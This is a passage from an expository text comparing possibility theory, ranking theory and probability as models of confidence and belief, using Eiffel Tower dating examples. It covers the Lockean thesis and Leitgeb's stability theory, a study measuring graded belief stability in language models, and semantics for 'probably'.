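If 1900 has possibility 0.5 and 1878 has 0.25, then "1900 or 1878" has 0.5, the higher of the two values. "And" has no matching rule. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) points out that the possibility of "A and B" cannot exceed the lower of the two values but can fall below it. For example, "1889 and 1900" has possibility 0 because the tower cannot have opened in both years.

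A proposition and its negation can both have possibility 1, so a high possibility does not amount to confidence. The theory measures certainty with a second quantity, called necessity:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

A proposition is therefore certain to the extent that its negation is implausible. An agent with no idea when the tower opened can give all four years possibility 1. Both "1889" and "not 1889" then have possibility 1 and necessity 0. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) describes this as a way of representing ignorance that probability theory lacks. Giving the four years equal probabilities would give "not 1889" a probability of 0.75, which is a fairly definite opinion.

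Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, define a possibility ordering without using numbers. It is complete, transitive, non-trivial and monotonic, and it satisfies one more axiom:

If A ≿ B, then (A or C) ≿ (B or C).

Qualitative additivity also requires the converse when C is incompatible with both A and B. Without the converse, adding C to both sides can turn a strict comparison into a tie but cannot reverse the comparison. An ordering by necessity satisfies the converse but not the forward direction.

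The max rule follows from the axiom. Suppose A ≿ B, and let C be A. The axiom then gives A ≿ (A or B), and monotonicity gives (A or B) ≿ A, so A and (A or B) are tied.

According to *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013), Dubois proved in 1986 that an ordering satisfies the possibility axioms exactly when some possibility measure represents it. Possibility theory therefore has no equivalent of the five-state ordering that obeys de Finetti's axioms but fits no probability function. A possibility measure that represents the ordering is easy to find, because the order of the worlds determines the order of all the propositions.

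### Negative ranking functions

A negative ranking function κ gives each world a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity if the agent rules the world out. At least one world must have rank 0. The ranks measure disbelief, which is why they are called negative, so a lower rank means greater plausibility. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its worlds, and therefore

κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

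In Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn's *Ranking Theory*, an agent believes A when κ(not A), the rank of "not A", is above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief. An agent cannot believe both A and its negation, because at least one of them contains a world with rank 0. If both have rank 0, the agent suspends judgment. The two-sided rank, κ(not A) − κ(A), is positive for belief in A, negative for disbelief and 0 for suspended judgment.

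Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

This is the degree to which the agent would disbelieve B on the supposition that A is true.

### The same four worlds in three systems

The table gives one agent's possible opinions about the tower under each system. Each possibility equals ½ raised to the power of its rank, so possibilities and ranks put the propositions in the same order.

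| Proposition | Probability | Possibility | Necessity | Rank of the proposition | Rank of its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1900 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1878 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1867 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1878 or 1867 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Not 1889 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1889 or 1867 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1889 or 1900 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

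All three systems rank the individual years in the same order, but they disagree about combinations of years. The probability function makes "not 1889" more likely than 1889, whereas the other two systems make 1889 more plausible than "not 1889". Those two also rank 1900 above "1878 or 1867", while the probability function ranks it below.

Possibilities and ranks also produce ties that the probability function does not. The agent finds 1900 more plausible than 1878, but "1889 or 1900" and "1889 or 1878" are equally plausible because 1889 determines the value of both. This tie violates qualitative additivity. Necessity distinguishes that pair, but it cannot distinguish "1889" from "1889 or 1867", even though the agent regards 1867 as possible. Dubois and Fargier call this kind of information loss the drowning effect.

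The dominated ordering described earlier, which has such a tie between 1889 and a tautology, is a possibility ordering, so Fitelson and McCarthy's accuracy argument counts against ordering one's confidence by possibility. Necessity orderings satisfy the condition they derived, because necessity is a Dempster–Shafer belief function. The necessity values in the table come from a support of 0.5 for {1889}, 0.25 for {1889, 1900}, 0.125 for {1878, 1889, 1900}, and 0.125 for the set of all four years.

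### Why the differences between ranks matter

An ordering of worlds determines every comparison in a possibility ordering, but it does not determine how a ranking function changes with new evidence. Suppose the agent finds a photograph of the tower dated 1879 and comes to believe, with firmness 1, that the tower opened before 1880. Spohn's rule shifts the "before 1880" worlds as one group and the remaining worlds as another, keeping the differences between ranks within each group. The worlds 1878 and 1867 move down by 2, so that the lower-ranked of them has rank 0. The other two worlds move up by 1, the firmness of the new belief.

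The table below shows the result, and what it would have been if 1867 had started at rank 5 instead of 3. The probability column assumes that the photograph raises the probability of "before 1880" to 0.7. The possibility column uses an ordinal rule that raises 1878 to 1, leaves 1867 unchanged, and caps the other two years at 0.5.

| Year | Probability | Possibility, ordinal rule | Rank | Rank if 1867 had started at 5 |
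|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1867 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 1 | 3 |
| 1889 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1900 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns began with the same ordering and received the same evidence, but 1867 ends up more plausible than 1900 in only one of them. The size of the gap between 1878 and 1867 caused this difference, so a ranking function contains more information than an ordering.

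The three systems now also disagree about single years. The ordinal rule makes 1889 and 1900 equally possible, although the photograph gave no reason to change their order. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) finds this kind of difference more generally. The two rules give similar results, but Spohn's better preserves the earlier opinions outside the observed proposition. A possibility theorist can avoid the loss by dividing possibilities instead of capping them, which corresponds to subtracting ranks. But division requires meaningful ratios between possibilities, so the approach is no longer purely ordinal. Kern-Isberner and colleagues regard the two theories as formally equivalent apart from this uncertainty about conditional possibility.

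An agent could hardly tell by introspection whether its disbelief in something is 3 or 5, so treating ranks as quantities needs some justification. Kern-Isberner and colleagues describe how to measure ranks by observing how an agent gives up beliefs in succession without replacing them. If the agent does so as ranking theory prescribes, its behaviour fixes its ranks up to multiplication by a positive constant, which gives them a ratio scale. Because the unit is arbitrary, a rank of 3 for one agent need not express the same degree of disbelief as a rank of 3 for another.

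### Ranks as orders of magnitude

Ranks can be converted into approximate probabilities by giving a proposition with rank k a probability of roughly ε^k, where ε is a very small number. Each additional rank is then a large drop in probability. With ε = 0.01, the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to relative probabilities of 1, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The last three add up to 0.010101, which is close to the largest of them, 0.01. Adding probabilities therefore corresponds to taking the minimum rank, while multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks. The approximation improves as ε approaches 0.

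Dubois and Fargier study orderings of this kind under the name of order-of-magnitude confidence relations. Their central feature is negligibility. For propositions that exclude one another:

If A ≻ B and A ≻ C, then A ≻ (B or C).

They add a rule of closeness: if A and B are equally plausible and C is no more plausible than they are, then A is also exactly as plausible as "B or C". Possibility orderings obey both rules, but probability orderings usually do not. With a fair die, for example, "1 or 2" is more likely than 3 and more likely than 4, but only as likely as "3 or 4". Dubois and Fargier prove that an ordering can satisfy negligibility and all the rules of comparative probability only if the agent ranks the worlds it takes seriously at different levels, with ties possible only among the three least plausible.

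Some ordinary probability functions satisfy negligibility. If 1889, 1900, 1878 and 1867 have probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, each year is more probable than all the years after it on the list combined. Dubois and Fargier call such probabilities big-stepped. The probabilities in this example agree with every strict comparison in the possibility ordering above and break its ties, so "1889 or 1867" is more likely than "1889". Another way to break ties is to ignore what two propositions have in common and compare the possibilities of what remains. This restores additivity, but equal confidence is no longer transitive. If horses X, Y and Z are equally plausible winners, "X or Z" ties with Y and Y ties with X, yet "X or Z" ranks above X.

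Ranks, which approximate probabilities by order of magnitude, can work well when the relevant events are rare. In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) compared ranks with a numerical probability model in diagnosing a car that would not start. The ranks identified the true fault as well as the numerical model did, but their performance worsened significantly when faults had prior probabilities above 0.03. In *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013) found that ranks and probabilities put faults in the same order in their diagnostic example, provided the ranking model included all the causal relations. They also identified network structures in which the two methods disagree.

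### What the max rule makes easier, and what it loses

A person can supply coarse ranks without estimating probabilities. For example, a mechanic may know that one fault is uncommon and another extremely rare without knowing how often either occurs. Spohn (2013) also argues in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* that his theory is computationally simpler than probability theory while sharing much of its structure.

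Revision is similarly simple. Kern-Isberner and colleagues imagine someone who knows nothing about Tweetie except the name and doesn't expect a penguin. This person learns that Tweetie is a bird and concludes that it can fly, then learns that it is a penguin and concludes that it can't. Adding and subtracting ranks produces both changes, and the new ranks can be revised in the same way when more evidence arrives. Judea Pearl used ranking functions for this kind of reasoning in a system he called Z, and *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) still uses them to draw conclusions from rules that have exceptions.

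Spohn leaves probability mainly because it has no satisfactory counterpart to plain belief. If an agent believes A and believes B, then "not A" and "not B" both have positive ranks. The rank of "not A or not B" is the lower of the two, so it is also positive, and the agent believes "A and B". *Parallel Belief Revision* (2013) notes that high probability lacks this property. If seven independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.48.

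The same rule leads to the most serious objection. Because alternatives never add up, "not 1889" would still have rank 1 if the agent considered fifty more years at rank 1, and the agent would go on believing in 1889 however many such years there were. In a large lottery, an agent who believes of each ticket that it will lose must also believe that no ticket will win. Giving every ticket rank 0 avoids this, but then the agent has no opinion about whether a particular ticket will lose. The max rule therefore suits questions where one candidate is far more plausible than the rest, and works badly when many candidates have similar chances.

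This objection concerns alternatives, and ranking theory does let independent evidence accumulate. Suppose two independent guidebooks give the date as 1889, and the agent assigns rank 1 to the first being wrong and rank 1 to the second being wrong. Both being wrong then has rank 1 + 1 = 2, so the second guidebook makes the agent's belief in the date firmer.

### Tests on people and the lack of tests on language models

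Both theories describe how an agent ought to arrange its opinions, and there is little direct evidence about whether anyone follows them. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) report six experiments in which university students ranked their disbelief from 0 ("not surprising") to infinity ("impossible"). They conclude that people can use such ranks reliably and generally avoid disbelieving both a proposition and its negation, but average the ranks of alternatives instead of taking the minimum.

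The data support the negative finding about alternatives well. In the first experiment, with 168 students, the median disbelief that a Quebec native spoke only Spanish was 5, and the median for only Urdu was 10. The median for "Spanish or Urdu" was 8, but under the minimum rule it should have been about 5. In a later experiment with 200 students, 31% of answers matched the minimum and 37% lay between the minimum and the maximum. These intermediate answers don't support probability theory either, because they violate monotonicity. "Spanish" entails "Spanish or Urdu", so it cannot deserve less disbelief than "Spanish or Urdu" does. The exception to the rule about negations was a lottery in which the participant held 900 of 1,000 tickets. Many students expressed some disbelief in both winning and losing it.

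The evidence is weaker for Go and Anderson's claim that ranks track objective probabilities more closely than probability estimates do. In a hide-and-seek game with 201 participants, two-sided ranks correlated less strongly with the true probabilities (0.77) than probability estimates did (0.87). The claim depends on a condition in which all three rooms were equally likely. When the opponent was hiding in that condition, 56% of participants' ranks matched the true distribution, compared with 31% of their probability estimates. But ranks counted as a match if they were equal for the three rooms, whereas probability estimates also had to be close to one third.

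Their results on Ellsberg's urn bear on whether his subjects' bets reveal their confidence. Among 290 participants, 49% made the paradoxical pair of choices in their first bets, but only 9% gave ranks with the same pattern. This supports the view that people who avoid bets with unknown chances need not be surer of red than of black. It is less clear that using ranks explains the difference, because ranks allow ties and a single bet does not. When participants could express indifference by dividing their choices over four rounds, the combined figure for bets fell to 1.4%.

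As of October 2026, nobody appears to have applied either theory to language models' confidence statements. The closest work uses possibility theory elsewhere in machine learning. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses it to represent uncertainty in neural networks, and *Π-NeSy* (2025) connects a neural network to a system of possibilistic if-then rules.

A test of whether a language model's confidence follows a possibility ordering would have to allow ties. For any such ordering, some big-stepped probability function agrees with all the strict comparisons, so the linear programming test would find those comparisons coherent. The model would fail only if it also gave, for example, equal confidence to "1889" and "1889 or 1867" while ranking "1867" above a contradiction. A prompt that forced it to choose between the two claims would hide that tie.

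## How confidence relates to plain belief

Ranking theory includes a definition of belief. Probability theory does not, so anyone who represents confidence with probabilities needs a further rule for when confidence amounts to belief.

### The Lockean thesis

The simplest rule is that to believe something is to be confident enough of it. The philosopher Richard Foley called this the Lockean thesis, because he found hints of it in John Locke's remarks on degrees of assent. It sets a threshold t:

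An agent believes A exactly when P(A) ≥ t.

The threshold t may change with the context, but it is normally above one half, so that no agent with coherent credences believes both a claim and its negation. Suppose t is 0.9, and a chatbot has a credence of 0.85 that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and 0.95 that it opened before 1900. By the Lockean thesis, the chatbot believes that the tower opened before 1900 but not that it opened in 1889.

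The thesis applies to rankings as well as numbers. If an agent believes A and ranks B at least as high as A, it must also believe B. An agent can therefore violate the thesis without stating a number, by believing one claim but not another that it ranks higher. Given monotonicity, the agent must also believe everything that any one of its beliefs entails, but not necessarily a conclusion that follows only from several beliefs together.

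### The lottery and preface paradoxes

Closure under conjunction is the rule that an agent who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". This rule holds in ranking theory but conflicts with the Lockean thesis.

Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold is 0.95. Each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. The probability that k particular tickets all lose is

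P(tickets 1 to k all lose) = 1 − k/100

The agent therefore believes that the first five tickets will all lose (0.95) but not that the first six will (0.94). Closure under conjunction would require the agent to combine its 100 beliefs about individual tickets into the belief that every ticket will lose, which has probability 0. The agent is also certain that one ticket will win, so its beliefs would contradict each other. Any threshold t below 1 leads to the same conflict in a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets, which is 1,000 tickets for a threshold of 0.999.

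The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, arises without a lottery. A historian writes a book containing 300 claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the probability of at least one error is about 0.951. With a threshold of 0.95, the historian believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false.

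One can answer the lottery paradox by denying that anyone should believe that a particular ticket will lose, and saying only that it very likely will. This answer is harder to accept for the preface paradox, because the historian would have to stop believing claims that years of research support.

Besides these two difficulties, Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* lists the problem of merely statistical evidence. Many people are reluctant to believe that a ticket has lost just because the odds were 99 to 1 against it, but readily believe a newspaper's report of the winning number. They may do so even if newspapers misprint such numbers more than once in a hundred. A threshold on probability cannot explain this difference, because people more readily believe the less probable claim.

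### Giving up closure or requiring certainty

Some philosophers keep the Lockean thesis and give up closure. The historian's beliefs cannot all be true, but the credences behind them are coherent, so a trader could not exploit them. Combining a few firm beliefs is also usually safe without closure. The probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false, so two beliefs with credences of 0.99 have a conjunction with a credence of at least 0.98. Only arguments with many premises are at risk. The objection is that people constantly reason from several beliefs at once. Someone who believes that a train leaves at nine and that the station is an hour away concludes that they must set off by eight, without first calculating the probability that both beliefs are true.

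Others raise the threshold to 1, which Douven and Rott call the "probability 1 requirement". This restores closure, since any finite conjunction of claims with probability 1 also has probability 1. But it leaves very few beliefs, because hardly anyone would pay the full dollar for a contract that pays $1 if the tower opened in 1889. Ordinary evidence also cannot dislodge such a belief, because a claim with probability 1 keeps that probability after the agent learns anything to which it had given a positive probability.

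### Leitgeb's stability theory

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps both closure and thresholds below 1 by adding a condition on how confidence responds to evidence. The condition uses conditional probability, the probability of X on the supposition that Y is true:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

A set of Leitgeb's slides, *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, states the definition for a threshold r:

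X is stable exactly when P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has P(Y) > 0.

Under this rule, no evidence can lower confidence in X to the threshold unless it rules X out. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains that the rule applies to the agent's logically strongest belief, the conjunction of everything it believes. The agent then believes whatever this conjunction entails. Closure follows because if the conjunction entails A and entails B, it also entails "A and B".

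With finitely many states, one need not check every possible Y. The worst evidence for X eliminates all the states in X except the least probable one and eliminates nothing outside X. If X has a probability below 1, it is therefore stable exactly when every state s in X satisfies

P(s) / (P(s) + P(not X)) > r

For r = ½, this means each state in X must be more probable than "not X", which a confidence ordering is enough to determine. For r = ¾, each state must be more than three times as probable as "not X", and determining that requires a ratio scale.

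Suppose Ana and Ben both have a credence of 0.80 that the Eiffel Tower opened before 1900, but divide it differently among three years:

| Proposition | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1878 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1867 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1900 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Before 1900 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Before 1900, given that it was 1867 or 1900 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

With r = ½, "before 1900" is stable for Ana, because she considers each of the three earlier years more probable than 1900. It is not stable for Ben. If he learned that the tower opened in 1867 or 1900, his credence in "before 1900" would fall to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43.

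The same figures show how stability reconciles closure with a Lockean threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, Ben would believe "before 1900" (0.80) and "not 1867" (0.85), but not their conjunction, "1889 or 1878" (0.65). Ana would believe "before 1900" but not "not 1867" (0.77), and her beliefs at that threshold are closed under conjunction. In general, if X is stable, the propositions that meet a threshold of P(X) are exactly those that X entails. Any other proposition leaves out some state in X, and that state is more probable than everything outside X combined, so the proposition falls below the threshold. For Ben, the strongest stable belief is "not 1867", so his threshold would have to be 0.85.

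The theory's main drawback is that stability depends on how finely an agent divides the possibilities. If Ana tosses a fair coin and distinguishes heads from tails within each year, "1867 and heads" has a probability of 0.115. This is less than the 0.20 for 1900, so "before 1900" is no longer stable, although the coin has nothing to do with the tower. In the lottery, an agent who distinguishes all 100 possible winners can't believe that any particular ticket will lose, but an agent who asks only whether ticket 17 will win can believe that it won't. The preface case is harder, because if the historian distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, the strongest stable belief is only that at least one of the 300 claims is true.

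According to Douven and Rott, Rott criticised Leitgeb's theory in 2017 as overly sceptical. He calculated how likely a randomly chosen probability distribution is to produce an informative set of beliefs, and argued that a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly does much better. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) examines a somewhat stronger version of stability and rejects it for placing implausible constraints on what agents can believe. It also rejects the underlying idea that rational belief should be stable in anything like Leitgeb's way, since a reasonable person can believe something and still recognise evidence that would change their mind.

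### A graded measure of stability for language models

Even if rationality doesn't require beliefs to be stable, a single credence leaves out how stable a belief is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model with similar support for "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If the model also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

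They replaced Leitgeb's yes-or-no condition with a proportion. For a model's belief P, let X be the set of statements that the model does not disbelieve, leaving out P itself. The graded stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X)

A belief that stays above the threshold t for 900 of 1,000 such statements has a graded stability of 0.9. Leitgeb's rule applies to an agent's strongest belief, but this measure scores every belief.

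The study covered 12 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models were released between February 2024 and March 2025, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems. The statements were about the locations of cities, the conditions that drugs treat, and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates, about which a model should suspend judgment.

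Dies and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal states to classify statements as True, False or Neither, using the statements' actual status as labels, and calibrated its scores on separate statements. For a new statement, the probe gives a probability for each class. They counted the statement as a belief if True was the most probable class, a disbelief if False was, and a suspended judgment if Neither was. Non-disbeliefs include both beliefs and suspended judgments. For Llama 3.1 70B, the city statements yielded 628 beliefs and 1,212 non-disbeliefs. Pairing each belief with each non-disbelief gives about 760,000 pairs to score.

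To estimate Pr(P | x), they trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P." They labelled these sentences using a three-valued logic by William Cooper and John Cantwell. If x is True or Neither, the sentence gets the same label as P, and if x is False, the sentence is labelled Neither. The estimate is the probability this probe assigns to True.

### The threshold and the conditional estimate

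For each model and domain, Dies and colleagues set the threshold t to the lowest True probability among the model's beliefs, which is the highest threshold that all of those beliefs meet. They wanted t to come from the model's own boundary between belief and non-belief rather than choose it themselves. They describe t as a floor of support and do not offer it as a standard of rationality.

With three classes, True can be the most probable class with a probability just above one third, so the threshold t can fall to about 0.33. The measured thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557, and at least 20 of the 36 combinations of model and domain had a threshold below 0.5, which Leitgeb's definition does not allow. At a threshold of 0.357, a belief would count as persisting even if the probe gave "Given x, P" probabilities of 0.36 for True and 0.64 for False. The threshold also depends only on the model's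 least supported belief, so one unusual statement can change it.

The conditional estimate departs further from the theory. Under the Cooper–Cantwell labels, "Given x, P" is True exactly when x is not False and P is True, so its True probability is the joint probability that both hold. A conditional probability would divide this by the probability of the condition. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in x and 0.6 in P, the two are independent, and the label Neither has probability 0. The joint probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while the conditional probability is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, P would fail the test even though x is irrelevant to P.

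Dies and colleagues deliberately left the conditional estimate undivided. They wanted it on the same scale as the threshold, which is itself an undivided True probability on the three-class scale. They also wanted a shift from True towards Neither to count against a belief, and dividing by the combined probability of True and False would discard the probability of Neither. The choice affects the scores themselves more than comparisons between beliefs within a model. If all the statements were independent, doubt about x would lower the estimate for every belief by the same factor, and graded stability would depend almost entirely on P's own probability.

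They also computed a normalized score, which estimates probabilities for all nine combinations of status for x and P, then divides the probability that x is not False and P is True by the probability that x is not False and P is either True or False. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with median rank correlations of 0.78 for cities, 0.81 for drugs and 0.71 for words. But the normalized scores clustered near 1 in all three domains, as one would expect if most statements about other cities or drugs have no bearing on P. This suggests that much of the instability under the main method comes from probability moving to Neither. Graded stability is therefore better evidence of how a model's beliefs rank in stability than of how stable each one is.

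### What single-claim probability leaves out

The main method gave these results:

| Measure | City locations | Drug uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean graded stability, median across models | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of variation that single-claim probability explains, median | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between models in the remaining variation, median | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
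| Distance from coherence, median | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Dies and colleagues tested whether graded stability merely repeats how strongly a model supports each claim. They fitted a smooth curve that predicts a belief's stability from its True probability. On beliefs not used to fit it, the curve left 54% of the variation in stability unexplained for cities, 61% for drugs and 53% for words.

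Some of that remainder could be noise in the probes. But 99.0% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, so different models tended to have unusually stable or unstable beliefs about the same statements. Noise specific to each model wouldn't produce this agreement. However, Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could come from the wording of the statements or the shared probing method rather than from relations among the models' beliefs. The correlations are also modest, and with the normalized method the median for cities falls to 0.05.

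### How close the estimates are to coherence

The probes estimated the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" separately, so nothing guaranteed that they would fit together. Dies and colleagues called a pair exactly coherent if a single probability distribution over the nine combinations could produce all three sets of estimates. Writing T, F and N for the probabilities of True, False and Neither, they proved that this is possible exactly when

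T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)
F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)
F(x) ≤ N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

At most 0.206% of pairs met all these conditions for any model and domain. The most common failure was that the estimates exceeded the upper limit on Neither, which happened in 68% to 97% of pairs depending on the model and domain. Dies and colleagues point out that this limit is usually tight, because N(P) is small for most beliefs and F(x) is small for most non-disbeliefs. The training data may also have contributed, because they gave the nine combinations equal weight and five of the nine are labeled Neither, whereas the test pairs contained only statements that the probe had classified as beliefs or suspended judgments.

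Because a tiny violation counts as much as a large one in this test, they also measured how far the nine probabilities for each pair would have to move to become coherent, using the root mean square of the nine changes. The median distances were 0.015 to 0.062, which correspond to 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability. They describe these distances as modest.

Averaging over nine numbers makes individual violations look smaller, though. A pair that exceeds the limit on F(given x, P) by 0.10, with room to spare on the other limits, has a distance of only about 0.03. For Llama 3.2 3B's drug statements, 87.9% of pairs exceeded the upper limit on Neither, by 0.276 on average. Moreover, the analysis takes one pair at a time, and pairs that are each coherent can still be jointly incoherent. (Tests that ask models for their confidence directly come later.)

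### Stability under conversational challenge

Dies and colleagues then tested whether graded stability predicts how a model behaves when someone doubts its answer. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same True probability, with an average difference of at most 0.0055, but different graded stability. The model judged whether each statement was true or false. The researchers then sent it three messages in which they expressed doubt and asked it to check again, without offering evidence. After each message, they recorded the probability of the model's original answer, and averaged the absolute changes from one round to the next.

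The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain (83.3%). The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. It included zero in the other 24. The 36 results are not independent, since all the models judged statements from the same three collections. With the normalized method, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 72.2% of the combinations.

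This is fair evidence of a weak tendency, but the test differs from the theory in two ways. First, it does not measure Pr(P | x), because a message of doubt is not a proposition x on which the model conditions its belief. Second, it records the size of each change but not its direction, so a model that became more confident in its original answer after a challenge would count as having moved, just like one that backed down. A model can also hold firmly to a mistake, so Dies and colleagues advise against treating graded stability as a score to maximise.

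## What follows from "probably" and "more likely than"

Confidence words commit a speaker to some further claims but not others. If Ana says that the Eiffel Tower probably opened before 1900, she must accept that it may have, but she need not accept that it certainly did. Linguists use such inferences as evidence about meaning. If an account of "probably" treats as valid an inference that competent speakers clearly reject, or treats as invalid one they clearly accept, that is evidence against the account.

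This evidence needs some filtering, because speakers make mistakes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that many people call a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. If linguists treated those answers as correct, "more likely than" would follow almost no logical rules.

### Yalcin's test inferences

In 2010 the philosopher Seth Yalcin listed inferences that any account of "probably" and "at least as likely as" should get right. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard, 2013) condenses his list, adds a pattern from the linguist Daniel Lassiter, and reads "probably A" as "A is more likely than not A". In the table, A ≿ B stands for "A is at least as likely as B", and the last column concerns an account by the linguist Angelika Kratzer.

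| Inference | Example | Valid? | Valid for Kratzer (1991)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably A, so not probably not A | It will probably rain, so it's not true that it will probably stay dry. | Yes | Yes |
| Probably (A and B), so probably A | Ann and Bob will probably both come, so Ann will probably come. | Yes | Yes |
| Probably A, so probably (A or B) | It will probably rain, so it will probably rain or snow. | Yes | Yes |
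| Probably A, so possibly A | Ann will probably come, so it's possible that she will. | Yes | Yes |
| B ≿ A and probably A, so probably B | Bob is at least as likely to come as Ann, who will probably come, so Bob will probably come. | Yes | No |
| A without B is possible, so "A or B" is likelier than B | Ann may come without Bob, so "Ann or Bob will come" is likelier than "Bob will come". | Yes | No |
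| A ≿ B and A ≿ C, so A ≿ (B or C) | Ann is at least as likely to win as Bob, and as Cal, so she is at least as likely to win as one of those two. | No | Yes |
| A ≿ not A, so A ≿ B | Heads is at least as likely as tails, so heads is at least as likely as tomorrow's sunrise. | No | Yes |
| Probably A, so A ≿ B | It will probably rain, so rain is at least as likely as tomorrow's sunrise. | No | Yes |

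### Kratzer's ranking of worlds and the disjunction problem

Kratzer wanted an account without numbers, since knowing what "probably" means doesn't give anyone the precise quantities that mathematicians work with. Her 1991 account starts from a ranking of the worlds that the available information leaves open. It then gives this rule:

A ≿ B is true exactly when, for every world where B is true, some world where A is true ranks at least as high.

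When there are finitely many worlds and the ranking is complete, the rule gives the same comparisons as possibility theory. It therefore shares that theory's problem of never letting several alternatives together count as more likely than a single one that is more likely than each of them.

Suppose that A ≿ B and A ≿ C, and take any world where "B or C" is true. If B is true there, then some world where A is true ranks at least as high, because A ≿ B. If C is true there, the same follows from A ≿ C. Therefore A ≿ (B or C), a result called the disjunction problem.

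A fair die is a counterexample to this inference. It is at least as likely to land on 1 as on 2, and at least as likely to land on 1 as on 3, but "2 or 3" has a probability of 2/6 and 1 has only 1/6. Repeating the inference for the remaining faces would imply that the die is at least as likely to land on 1 as not. Now suppose the die is slightly loaded, so that 1 has a probability of 0.20 and every other face has 0.16. A ranking of the six outcomes then puts 1 alone at the top, and on Kratzer's account "it will probably land on 1" is true, although the odds are 4 to 1 against.

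The fair die also shows why the account misses two valid patterns. All six outcomes rank equally, so the account makes "1 or 2" no likelier than 1. It also makes 1 at least as likely as "some number from 1 to 6", which is certain and so probable. Yet it does not make 1 probable, because the other faces rank just as high.

Holliday and Icard cite a theorem of Joseph Halpern's that gives a complete set of axioms for the account, meaning that all its valid inferences follow from them. The disjunction pattern is one of those axioms, so one can't simply delete the faulty inference and keep the rest.

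Kratzer proposed a different rule in 2012. Under this rule, A ≿ B holds unless, among the worlds that A and B don't share, some B-world ranks above every A-world. This resembles the device described earlier for breaking ties in possibility theory, and it makes "1 or 2" more likely than 1. But as Lassiter observed, the disjunction problem returns whenever A shares no worlds with "B or C". The outcomes 1, 2 and 3 share no worlds, so the same die example also refutes the new rule.

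### Probability semantics and the repaired ranking

Yalcin and Lassiter concluded that the meaning of these words involves probability. On their account, A ≿ B is true when P(A) ≥ P(B), so "probably A" is true when P(A) is above one half. All the valid patterns in the table hold on this account, and all the invalid ones fail. For example, if P(B) ≥ P(A) and P(A) > ½, then P(B) > ½.

Holliday and Icard question whether the inferences require such strong assumptions. They keep numbers from 0 to 1 but ask only that the numbers obey qualitative additivity, and this weaker account also gets every pattern in the table right. Additivity has intuitive support. "Brazil or Qatar is at least as likely to win the World Cup as the United States or Qatar" seems to mean the same as "Brazil is at least as likely to win as the United States", and everyone in a preliminary online survey agreed that such pairs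 are equivalent.

The two accounts first disagree when there are five states, as in the ordering that satisfies de Finetti's axioms but fits no probability function. Holliday and Icard turn that ordering into four claims about football:

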